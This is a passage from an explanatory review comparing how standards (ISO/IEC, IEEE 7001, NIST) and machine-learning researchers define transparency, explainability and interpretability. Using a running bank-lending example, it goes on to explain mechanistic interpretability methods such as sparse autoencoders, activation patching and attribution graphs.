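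The levels for users changed more. The July paper leaves level 5 undefined for users, at least for robots. In the August draft, level 5 is a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context. Level 1 broadens from a manual to accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation. Schor and colleagues found no significant differences between the August draft and the published standard in the parts they used. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* also describes the published version as having five levels for every group.

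Schor and colleagues used only the definition of transparency and the levels for users, so their comparison doesn't cover the definition of explainability or the levels for other groups. Anyone who needs the exact wording of those for a contract should take it from the published standard, not the 2021 paper.

### NIST: what, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three terms in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

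NIST's "why" is easy to misread. NIST associates explainability with the mechanisms that underlie a system's operation, and interpretability with the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. Suppose the lending network gives an application a score of 480 and the bank refuses it. Transparency covers a record of the score and the refusal. Explainability covers how the network combined postcode and income to reach 480. Interpretability covers what the score means, which is that the risk of default is high and the bank therefore shouldn't lend. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may well want to know about the postcode, which NIST would put under "how", and so under explainability.

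In NIST IR 8367, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), David Broniatowski draws on psychology to support the distinction. He argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements because people use them for different things. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that somebody can improve the algorithm. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's own goals and values. An engineer debugging the lending network needs an explanation, but an interpretation may be more useful to a loan officer making a decision.

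This division is sharper than any in the ISO/IEC documents. TS 6254 puts both under explainability, so developers have to translate "interpretability" whenever they move between the two vocabularies.

NIST deals with false reasons in another document, NIST IR 8312 (2021), which sets out four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, the intended audience should be able to understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The first principle, that a system should give reasons, is independent of the third, that they should be accurate. The bank's false explanation about low income therefore still counts as an explanation for NIST, as it seems to for ISO/IEC, but it fails the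 third principle. It would not count as transparency under IEEE 7001.

The principles had critics at the IEEE. In IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE SA Comments for the First Public Draft* (2020), the AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the organisation's American branch, called them "at times overlapping, inconsistent, and ill-defined" and complained that the draft did not show how to measure an explanation against them. The committee proposed five types of explanation that every system should be able to provide:

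- the reasons for a decision, in non-technical language
- who is responsible for the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- what data went into the decision and into training
- the evidence that the system is accurate, secure and robust
- the system's effects on individuals and society

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, much of this list is transparency rather than explainability, since a contact address for appeals and a record of safety tests don't give anyone the reasons for a decision. The committee also objected that NIST had organised its types of explanation around stakeholders. It thought designers would find it easier to decide first what the system must be able to provide, and then who receives it. Another part of the same organisation was then working on IEEE 7001, which is organised entirely around stakeholders.

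*Can AI Explain Itself?*, a legal commentary on the same draft, raised the opposite concern, that developers might have to provide too many kinds of explanation. It also questioned whether a technical standard should cover how humans understand explanations.

### Other IEEE work on explainability

IEEE 2894-2024 is a guide to explainable AI, a field that IEEE describes as aiming to make the results of AI systems more understandable to humans. In IEEE 7001, by contrast, explainability concerns a system's internal state and decision-making. The guide defines explainable AI and covers the types of method, when each type is suitable and how to evaluate performance. IEEE (2024) says it provides "measurable solutions" for evaluating how explainable a system is. Because the guide is a handbook for people choosing methods, its purpose is closer to that of TS 6254 than to that of IEEE 7001, which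 has a scale for each audience.

In November 2025 the IEEE also approved a project to define when a system can be called explainable. According to the project description, the planned *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* will set mandatory and optional requirements and distinguish partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones. The description applies the label to methods and algorithms as well as whole systems, and it doesn't mention an audience. If the final text doesn't either, the bank could have an algorithm that is "fully explainable" under the IEEE standard and still need to specify whom it is explainable to under TS 6254.

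### Seven documents compared

The comparison by Genovesi and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much such documents differ on transparency. Besides ISO/IEC 22989, it covers the AI Act, the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, a specification from the German electrical engineering association VDE, a guideline from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and IEEE 7000, a standard about ethical concerns in system design generally. It does not cover IEEE 7001, which is a separate standard.

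They used 24 criteria. One was whether the document defined transparency or a closely related term. Three concerned stages in a system's life (such as design or retirement), eleven concerned the kind of information (such as training data, known limits or business interests), and nine concerned the audience. A document scored "yes" on a criterion if it distinctly adopted the idea, even by clear implication, and "no" if it didn't refer to it. It scored "unclear" if it possibly gave implicit support or if the raters could not fully agree.

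Their results table contains 168 ratings, which add up as follows.

| Document | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| AI Act | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| OECD classification framework | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Fraunhofer IAIS guideline | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| IEEE 7000 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **115** | **28** | **25** |

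The totals do not rank the documents, because a "yes" can make a document less strict, as it does on the criterion of whether a document limits its demands to the current state of the art. The totals also hide most of the disagreement. ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 have identical totals but received the same rating on only 12 of the 24 criteria. Unlike IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 22989 relates transparency to a model's trained weights and to explanations of particular outputs, while IEEE 7000 relates it to the consequences of a system and the business interests behind it. ISO/IEC 22989 also matches the AI Act on only 12 criteria, so following the ISO/IEC terminology may not be enough to comply with the Act.

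Only five criteria received a "yes" for all seven documents: they all set requirements for development, set requirements for operation, cover training data, call for transparency to suit its audience, and name users as an audience. Only two name regulators as an audience. Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two of the documents have completely compatible conceptions of transparency, and attribute this partly to the tendency to list measures without first deciding their purpose.

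They call the work a pilot study, and it is a rough one. They chose the documents in discussions around a German standardisation roadmap, left out academic work, and had to interpret texts of very different kinds. The documents date from 2019 to 2024, so some predate the spread of large language models, and ISO/IEC 12792 was still a draft. The ratings are also inconsistent in places. In the text, they describe the OECD framework as an exception on development and operation, but in the table they give it a "yes" for both. Their rules allow a document to pass on naming users as an audience only if it also defines particular audiences, yet they pass ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 on the first criterion and fail them on the second. A few ratings could therefore change on review, though probably not enough to make the documents agree.

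### Could there be a single definition?

Genovesi and colleagues consider a standardised, widely accepted definition crucial for putting the AI Act into practice. When the Act was still a proposal, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) similarly asked, in *Get Your Act Together*, for its basic definitions and those of explainability research to be aligned. The IEEE 7001 working group, however, thought that arguably no ethical value can have a universally accepted definition. It therefore wrote a workable definition for its own standard and expected others to refine it for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare.

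These positions conflict less than they appear to. A developer who has to comply with a law needs to know what "transparent" means in that law. An authoritative definition for that law is enough, even if philosophers and roboticists don't accept it elsewhere. The IEEE drafters set such a definition for their own standard, and their argument is compatible with European standards bodies doing the same for the AI Act.

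The ISO/IEC definition is probably the best candidate for a common definition, since it appears in an International Standard, Europe has adopted it, and it is general enough that few people would object to it. But it is general because the words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave open every question that people disagree about. The IEEE definition answers some of those questions by requiring truth and information about causes, so fewer organisations are likely to adopt it. A shared list of what to disclose to whom, like the IEEE levels or the 24 criteria, would help a developer more than a shared definition. Genovesi and colleagues seem to accept this, since they offer their criteria as building blocks and agree that the documents differ partly because their purposes do.

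*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that no single standard can serve everyone who uses a general-purpose generative system, because its uses and users are effectively unlimited. A third of the policymakers it covers prioritized disclosure that AI was involved, compared with only 13–15% of end users and builders. If policymakers wrote a standard alone, they might therefore devote much of it to something most users care less about. This is a reason to set different requirements for different audiences, but not to change what a word means for each of them.

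Some researchers are still trying to unify the definitions. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four existing definitions of an explanation and combined them into one: information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, where the person represents a target group and the explanation has a context and a goal. This combined definition is close to the one in TS 6254. They then worked through two invented traffic scenarios, including one where an ambulance driver asks how to cross a junction safely, and concluded that the information must also be "provably correct" and must measurably improve understanding.

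The stricter version, from Leue and colleagues, requires an explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. They think this is achievable because engineers build the systems they have in mind from such models, but nobody builds a lending network that way. The requirement would rule out the false story about income, but it would also rule out much else, including approximations such as LIME's, even when they name the right cause.

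## What do machine-learning researchers mean by the words?

Machine-learning researchers had complained about their own vocabulary long before Leue and colleagues tried to unify it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the word. He thought people ask for interpretability when they want something that the usual measure of success, how well a model's predictions match the right answers, leaves out. For example, a bank also wants its lending model to be lawful and fair, and to keep working when the economy changes, but it can't easily express these goals as a formula for training to optimise.

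Lipton found five such aims in the literature: trust, clues about causes, reliability in new conditions, useful information for decision-makers, and fairness. Because these aims differ so much, he concluded that the word "interpretability" refers to several ideas. He divided them into *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, and *post-hoc interpretability*, which concerns what else people can learn from the model after training. Many later researchers start from this division, though some rename its parts.

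### Transparency in the research sense

Lipton calls a model transparent, as opposed to a black box, if a person can understand how it works from the model itself. This has little to do with disclosure, so a three-line scoring formula is transparent in this sense even if a bank keeps it secret, though probably not in the ISO/IEC sense. Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

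A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. (TS 6254 uses the same word for what people can do with the information they receive.) The three-parameter linear lending score easily meets this definition. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but a model's size matters as well as its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A loan officer might trace one refusal through a big tree by hand and still not understand the bank's policy as a whole.

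*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the linear score, *w*₁ is the number of points that an extra thousand pounds of income adds. A model loses this property if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton also warns against trusting readable weights too much. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

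*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton noted that deep learning had no such guarantee, which might worry a bank that retrains its model every month.

A model can have one form of transparency without another. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. The linear model's training is then still better understood, but its inputs are less meaningful than the network's. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

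Lipton's terms have since changed meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model produces its output, with no reference to training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton for the term but applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that could include a neural network with published weights, although Lipton used deep learning as his example of what lacks algorithmic transparency.

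### Faithful and plausible explanations

Post-hoc interpretability includes written reasons, visualisations, explanations of single predictions and comparisons with similar cases. Lipton considered these useful because people can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate, and a doctor may learn something from similar cases even if they don't show how the model works. Lipton also pointed out that human decision-makers have none of the three forms of transparency. When we call a person's decision understandable, we usually rely on the reasons they give afterwards.

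Those reasons may be false. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's logic. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Faithfulness is much harder to check than plausibility, because people can tell us whether an explanation convinces them but can't see the model's logic.

Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to write reasons for them by imitating what human players had said. Suppose the first model moves left purely out of a habit it acquired in training, and an enemy happens to be approaching from the right. The second model writes that the move was to avoid the enemy, since that is what a human player would say. Anyone watching would probably believe this explanation, even though the enemy had no effect on the move.

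In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) call an explanation transparent only if the user can readily understand it and its logic is essentially the system's. They use "justification" for an argument that a decision is correct, whether or not that argument reflects how the system made the decision. This is close to the meaning of "justification" in TS 6254. But Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the user's ability to understand the system's logic, so a justification alone wouldn't achieve it.

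### How could anyone test interpretability?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they understand. The definition covers both transparent models and post-hoc explanations. Their main complaint was that researchers' evidence for interpretability was mostly a feeling that they would know it when they saw it.

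They don't think every system needs it. People don't ask for explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, either because mistakes matter little or because the problem has been studied so thoroughly that they trust the results. Explanations are needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which engineers can often measure. For example, a bank may want a fair lending model but be unable to list in advance every way the model could be unfair. Explanations can help reveal such gaps.

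Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of evaluation. The table applies them to the bank.

| Evaluation | Who takes part | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task, or something close to it | Auditors search for unlawful refusals with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people, doing a simplified task | Members of the public use an explanation to predict the model's decision on a new application |
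| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; a formal measure stands in for people | An engineer counts the rules in a decision tree |

Application-grounded evaluation takes the most work but gives the best evidence, because it tests whether the explanation serves its purpose. Counting a model's rules takes little work, but it is convincing only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer rules better.

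The human-grounded tests also differ in how well they detect a false explanation. In one, people choose the better of two explanations, which mainly measures plausibility. In another, they predict the model's output. The false income rule from the postcode example agreed with the network in 95% of cases, so people who used it would do very well. In a third, people say what would have to change for the model to decide differently, and those who believed the income rule would fail.

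### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where a decision can seriously affect someone's life, developers should mostly give up on post-hoc explanations and build models that people can understand without them. She usually calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For instance, a bank could require that a credit score never falls when income rises. She doesn't believe a single definition of interpretability can serve every field.

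Rudin says researchers most commonly use "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates a black box. She objects that the imitation can match the black box's outputs but misrepresent how it computes them. Suppose a black box predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could match the predictions fairly accurately, while wrongly indicating that the black box predicts someone will be arrested because they are black.

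Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring tool used in the US justice system. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions". A summary could still matter to someone concerned about unequal results, but it doesn't show how the model makes its predictions.

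She also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and make it unnecessary. That is too strong. If the bank truthfully tells an applicant that their postcode caused the refusal, it leaves out nearly everything about the network but says nothing false. The argument works better against imitations of a whole model. If an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

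Leaving things out can also make an explanation useless. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two for a photograph of a dog, one as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network relies on, but not how it uses them.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful facts, such as those on a loan application. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team correct the data and its own assumptions, which improved the results much more. She also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as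 accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This is a reasonable demand to make of a bank, but it is harder to apply to images or text, where the inputs aren't a short list of meaningful facts. Rudin herself makes more modest claims about computer vision. Lipton adds that using transparent models to gain doctors' trust might get in the way of improving care.

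Interpretable models can mislead people, too. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) cites evidence that people without technical training wrongly assume the first question in a decision tree is the most important one.

### A passive property and an active one

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and criticized researchers for using interpretability and explainability interchangeably. They define interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a *passive* characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a person observing it. Explainability is *active* and covers anything a model does to clarify how it works. A short decision tree is interpretable without any added explanation. A neural network isn't interpretable, but it may become explainable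 through post-hoc methods.

The contrast doesn't hold up well in detail, though it is intuitive. With a method such as LIME, the analyst does the explaining and the model does nothing new. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' own list of terms, much like Doshi-Velez and Kim, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms, which sounds just as active as explainability.

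In their final definition, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an explainable AI as one that, "given an audience", produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Six years later, TS 6254 also tied explainability to an audience. Neither definition includes faithfulness, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention elsewhere that an explanation should be an accurate proxy for the decision-maker.

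### Synonyms, opposites, or part and whole

Other researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, found that "explain" and "interpret" mean the same in the dictionary. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss the two terms together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on how to separate them. Rudin comes closest to treating them as opposites, since she holds that people need explanations only because they failed to build an interpretable model.

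Researchers also treat some of these terms as parts of others, but they disagree about which belongs under which. Lipton makes transparency one branch of interpretability. Rosenfeld and Richardson do the same, but treat interpretability as a means to explainability. Beaudouin and colleagues instead put both explainability and interpretability under transparency. They use "transparency" to mean making information about a system's workings available, whether or not people can understand it, so even a machine-learning paper can use the word in something like the ISO/IEC sense. They acknowledge that others, such as Waltl and Vogl, make transparency a part of explainability.

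In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take the unusual position that neural networks are already explainable, because standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as to anything else. A complete causal account of how the lending network reached a score would be an explanation, even if its length and complexity made it hard to understand. They use *interpretation* to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

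Beisbart and Räz find this distinction arbitrary. Researchers who want to interpret a network normally have a model they don't understand, not an explanation they want to simplify. That seems right as a description of how researchers talk, and a bank's auditor would not accept a printout of 12,301 parameters as an explanation.

Sokol and Flach list 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, and find circular definitions, such as defining something as explainable when we can interpret it. They define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, which depends on the person's reasoning and background knowledge. Under their definition, a decision tree can grow too large to be explainable to most people, although its structure is still transparent. In Lipton's terms, such a tree would have lost simulatability, which is one form of transparency.

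### Do we need interpretability at all?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes that a general black box problem exists or is important. She argues that interpretability and similar words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a short list of rules, captures them. People often want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they may overlook other ways to achieve that purpose.

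The bank could look for discrimination, for example, by comparing refusal rates between groups or submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. It could then retrain the network on better data without anyone understanding a single unit. Lipton similarly argues that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing.

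Krishnan also argues that a causal account of a network may not provide the reasons people want. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The comparison works well for an applicant who wants to know whether a refusal was fair, but less well for an auditor who suspects that the network uses postcodes, because the auditor is asking about causes.

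Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded that there are other solutions, but deny that researchers should therefore stop trying to define interpretability, especially when so many confuse it with other concepts. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself and that, like money, it may be useful for many purposes. A person could look for a way to get each thing they want without money, but having money would be easier.

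The comparison with money is most persuasive when people don't yet know what is wrong. Pairs of test applications reveal only the kinds of discrimination that somebody thought to test for. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who could read the model would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

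Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts, and her advice to start from the purpose is sound. Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: having models work beyond the data they learned from, and having clinicians make good decisions with them. Interpretable design is then one of several possible remedies.

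### Has usage settled?

The words are not much more settled in 2026. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls interpretability "ill-defined", and Leue and colleagues find no universally applicable definition of an explainable system. They say they follow the distinctions of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but define interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a person understand it. Both definitions describe something a system does, so they drop the contrast between passive and active.

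Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model's inner workings. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) were concerned that different explanation methods can give incompatible accounts of the same model. They propose maintaining one readable imitation that must agree with the black box on every available observation, and revising it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They do not claim that it represents the model's "true reasoning". The bank's income rule would fail this test because it gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A more elaborate rule that still ignored postcodes would pass if it matched all 1,000, at least until a new application contradicted it.

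Since 2016, researchers have kept the division between models that people can understand directly and models that need an explanation afterwards. The division is imperfect, as Lipton acknowledged. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal components and their causal roles, falls on both sides. Researchers analyse a network after training, as they do with post-hoc methods, but they want to know how it works, which is what Lipton meant by transparency.

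## What does mechanistic interpretability explain?

Researchers might explain the lending network mechanistically by looking for the units that respond to an applicant's postcode, working out what the network does with that information, and altering those units to check that the score changes as they expect.

The word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning either. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and the term first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which then dominated research on image networks but were losing researchers' trust. The name later spread to research on language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it. The table applies each use to two possible studies of the lending network.

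| Use | What it covers | Changing postcodes and recording only the decisions | Finding activations that correlate with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | No | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if its authors belong to that community | Only if its authors belong to that community |
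| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes |

Only the narrow technical use of "mechanistic" requires causal evidence. If a supplier offers a bank "mechanistic" evidence, the bank should therefore ask whether anyone changed something inside the network and measured the effect.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which accepts only a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work, including the discovery of *induction heads*, which help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later has "Mrs" again, the model may predict "Okafor".

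It does this with attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head searches for a position that follows an earlier "Mrs", finds "Okafor" and makes that word more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small model with two layers of attention heads. Larger models use more complicated versions. Under the strict definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model detects that there is a pattern to continue, and how it gets from finding the earlier word to predicting it.

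### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a technical definition under which an explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers only the neural network. A language model's network produces a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Other software then picks one, and may also run searches, use tools or call other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this software as part of the system rather than the model.

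*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that exist in the network. The false income rule from the postcode example isn't ontic, however well it predicts decisions, because nothing in that network corresponds to an income threshold.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every step from cause to effect. A correlation between postcodes and refusals doesn't qualify. Neither does a statement of purpose, such as "this unit protects the bank from bad debts", unless somebody also shows what the unit does.

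An explanation is *falsifiable* if a test could show it is wrong. For example, an engineer who thinks a unit compares income with twice the debt can test this by predicting the unit's activation for a new applicant and then measuring it.

These conditions exclude LIME, which explains a simple imitation of the network. But they don't guarantee that any explanation will be short enough for a person to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this with a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. They consider this conjecture necessary for the whole project of mechanistic interpretability, but it remains unproven.

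### Sparse autoencoders: from units to features

A single unit may respond to things that seem unrelated. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network can store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units, which they call *superposition*. If they are right, studying one unit at a time will explain little, and researchers first have to find the combinations of units, called *features*, that each represent a single concept.

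A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find features. It takes the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a weighted sum of features that it has learned. Suppose that a layer has only two units, whose activations for some input are 5 and 4, and that the autoencoder has learned the features (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). It might write

(5, 4) = 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (0, 1)

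with feature strengths of 2, 5 and 0. But 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) also gives (5, 4), so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle which features are present. In the standard method, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the layer's real activations and the weighted sum, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large strengths. Both sums reproduce (5, 4) exactly. The strengths add up to 7 in the sum that uses (0.6, 0.8) and to 9 in the other, so training prefers the sum that uses (0.6, 0.8).

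The penalty leaves most features at zero on most inputs, which is what "sparse" means. It also makes the strengths of the remaining features too small. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by keeping only the strongest features for each input, commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the rest to zero. For a middle layer of a language model, researchers typically give the autoencoder four to eight times as many features as the layer has activations.

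The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers or language models read the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common. The guess can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Barez and colleagues describe how a specific feature can absorb a general one. In the lending network, a feature labelled "has debts" might stay at zero for applicants with car loans because a separate "car loan" feature activates instead. Anyone who trusted the label would undercount the applicants with debts. Other features never activate or duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set of features.

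### Activation patching: testing a cause

An autoencoder can suggest that a layer contains information about postcodes, but the network may not use that information. *Activation patching* tests whether it does by replacing a component's activation, usually with one from a run on another input. Ablation instead sets the activation to zero, which can push the network into a state that no real application would produce.

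Suppose that an engineer suspects ten units of passing on information about the postcode:

1. The engineer runs an application from a postcode that the network favours, called the *clean* input, and stores the activations. The score is 3.0.
2. The engineer changes only the postcode, to one that the network penalises. The score for this *corrupted* input is 0.5.
3. The engineer runs the corrupted input again, but replaces the activations of the ten units with the stored ones from the clean run. The rest of the network computes as usual. The score is now 2.5.

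The postcode made a difference of 2.5 points, and the patch restored 2.0 of them:

(2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 80%

This evidence is causal because only the ten activations differed between the last two runs, so they must have raised the score. For this pair of applications, changing them is enough to undo most of the postcode's effect.

The result does not show that the ten units make up 80% of the mechanism. Another group of units might also recover 80% on its own, and the two shares would add up to 160%. It also doesn't show that the network needs these units. To test that, the engineer could put the ten units' corrupted activations into the clean run. If the score fell only from 3.0 to 2.8, other units could evidently do the same job. The engineer still doesn't know how the ten units represent a postcode, or whether they matter for other applicants.

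The choice of score also affects the answer. If the bank lends to anyone who scores above 2.0, the patch turns a refusal into an offer, so an engineer who looked only at decisions would conclude that the patch recovered the whole effect. Barez and colleagues add that the percentage becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because the formula divides by a number near zero. The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero.

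Researchers use many such tests to find a *circuit*, the components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Testing every connection separately takes many runs. A faster method estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of how sensitive the output is to each activation. However, it can miss effects that are non-linear or depend on several components at once.

### Attribution graphs

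A circuit of whole layers and attention heads may still be hard to understand because each layer or head does many things. *Attribution graphs* instead show how features influence one another as a language model processes a single prompt.

Researchers train a replacement for the model's layers of units. Like an autoencoder, the replacement consists of features, only a few of which are active at once, but it learns to compute a layer's output from its input instead of rewriting the activations. The researchers then run a prompt through the replacement and record which features are active. For each pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one directly contributed to the later one. They remove weak connections, group similar features and name the groups. The resulting diagram connects the words of the prompt, through features, to the model's prediction.

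The replacement only approximates the original layers, so the graph can miss part of the computation. Barez and colleagues also explain that the method keeps the attention patterns fixed while it calculates the connections. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. To check whether the graph describes the original model, researchers have to change the features in question in that model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

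### How much have researchers explained?

*Completeness* is the share of a behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for. For an autoencoder, researchers often assess this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's *loss*, its error in predicting the next token, increases.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.4 with the reconstruction, and 6.0 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero. The reconstruction recovers (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the loss. Researchers can instead set each activation to its average value, which usually raises the loss less. If that gave a loss of 3.0, the same reconstruction would recover only (3.0 − 2.4) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 60%. A completeness figure therefore means little unless researchers state which baseline they used.

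Other measures have similar problems. *Behavioural coverage* is the share of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect, and researchers decide how large an effect must be to count. *Unexplained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction misses, though the missing part could be noise or something important. Barez and colleagues say that the typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for this range.

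Some of the strongest recent figures come from the AI startup Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the individual units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model, without using an autoencoder. When they set the weakest 92.2% of unit activations to zero on every run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the model's performance therefore seems to depend on a small share of strong activations at any one time.

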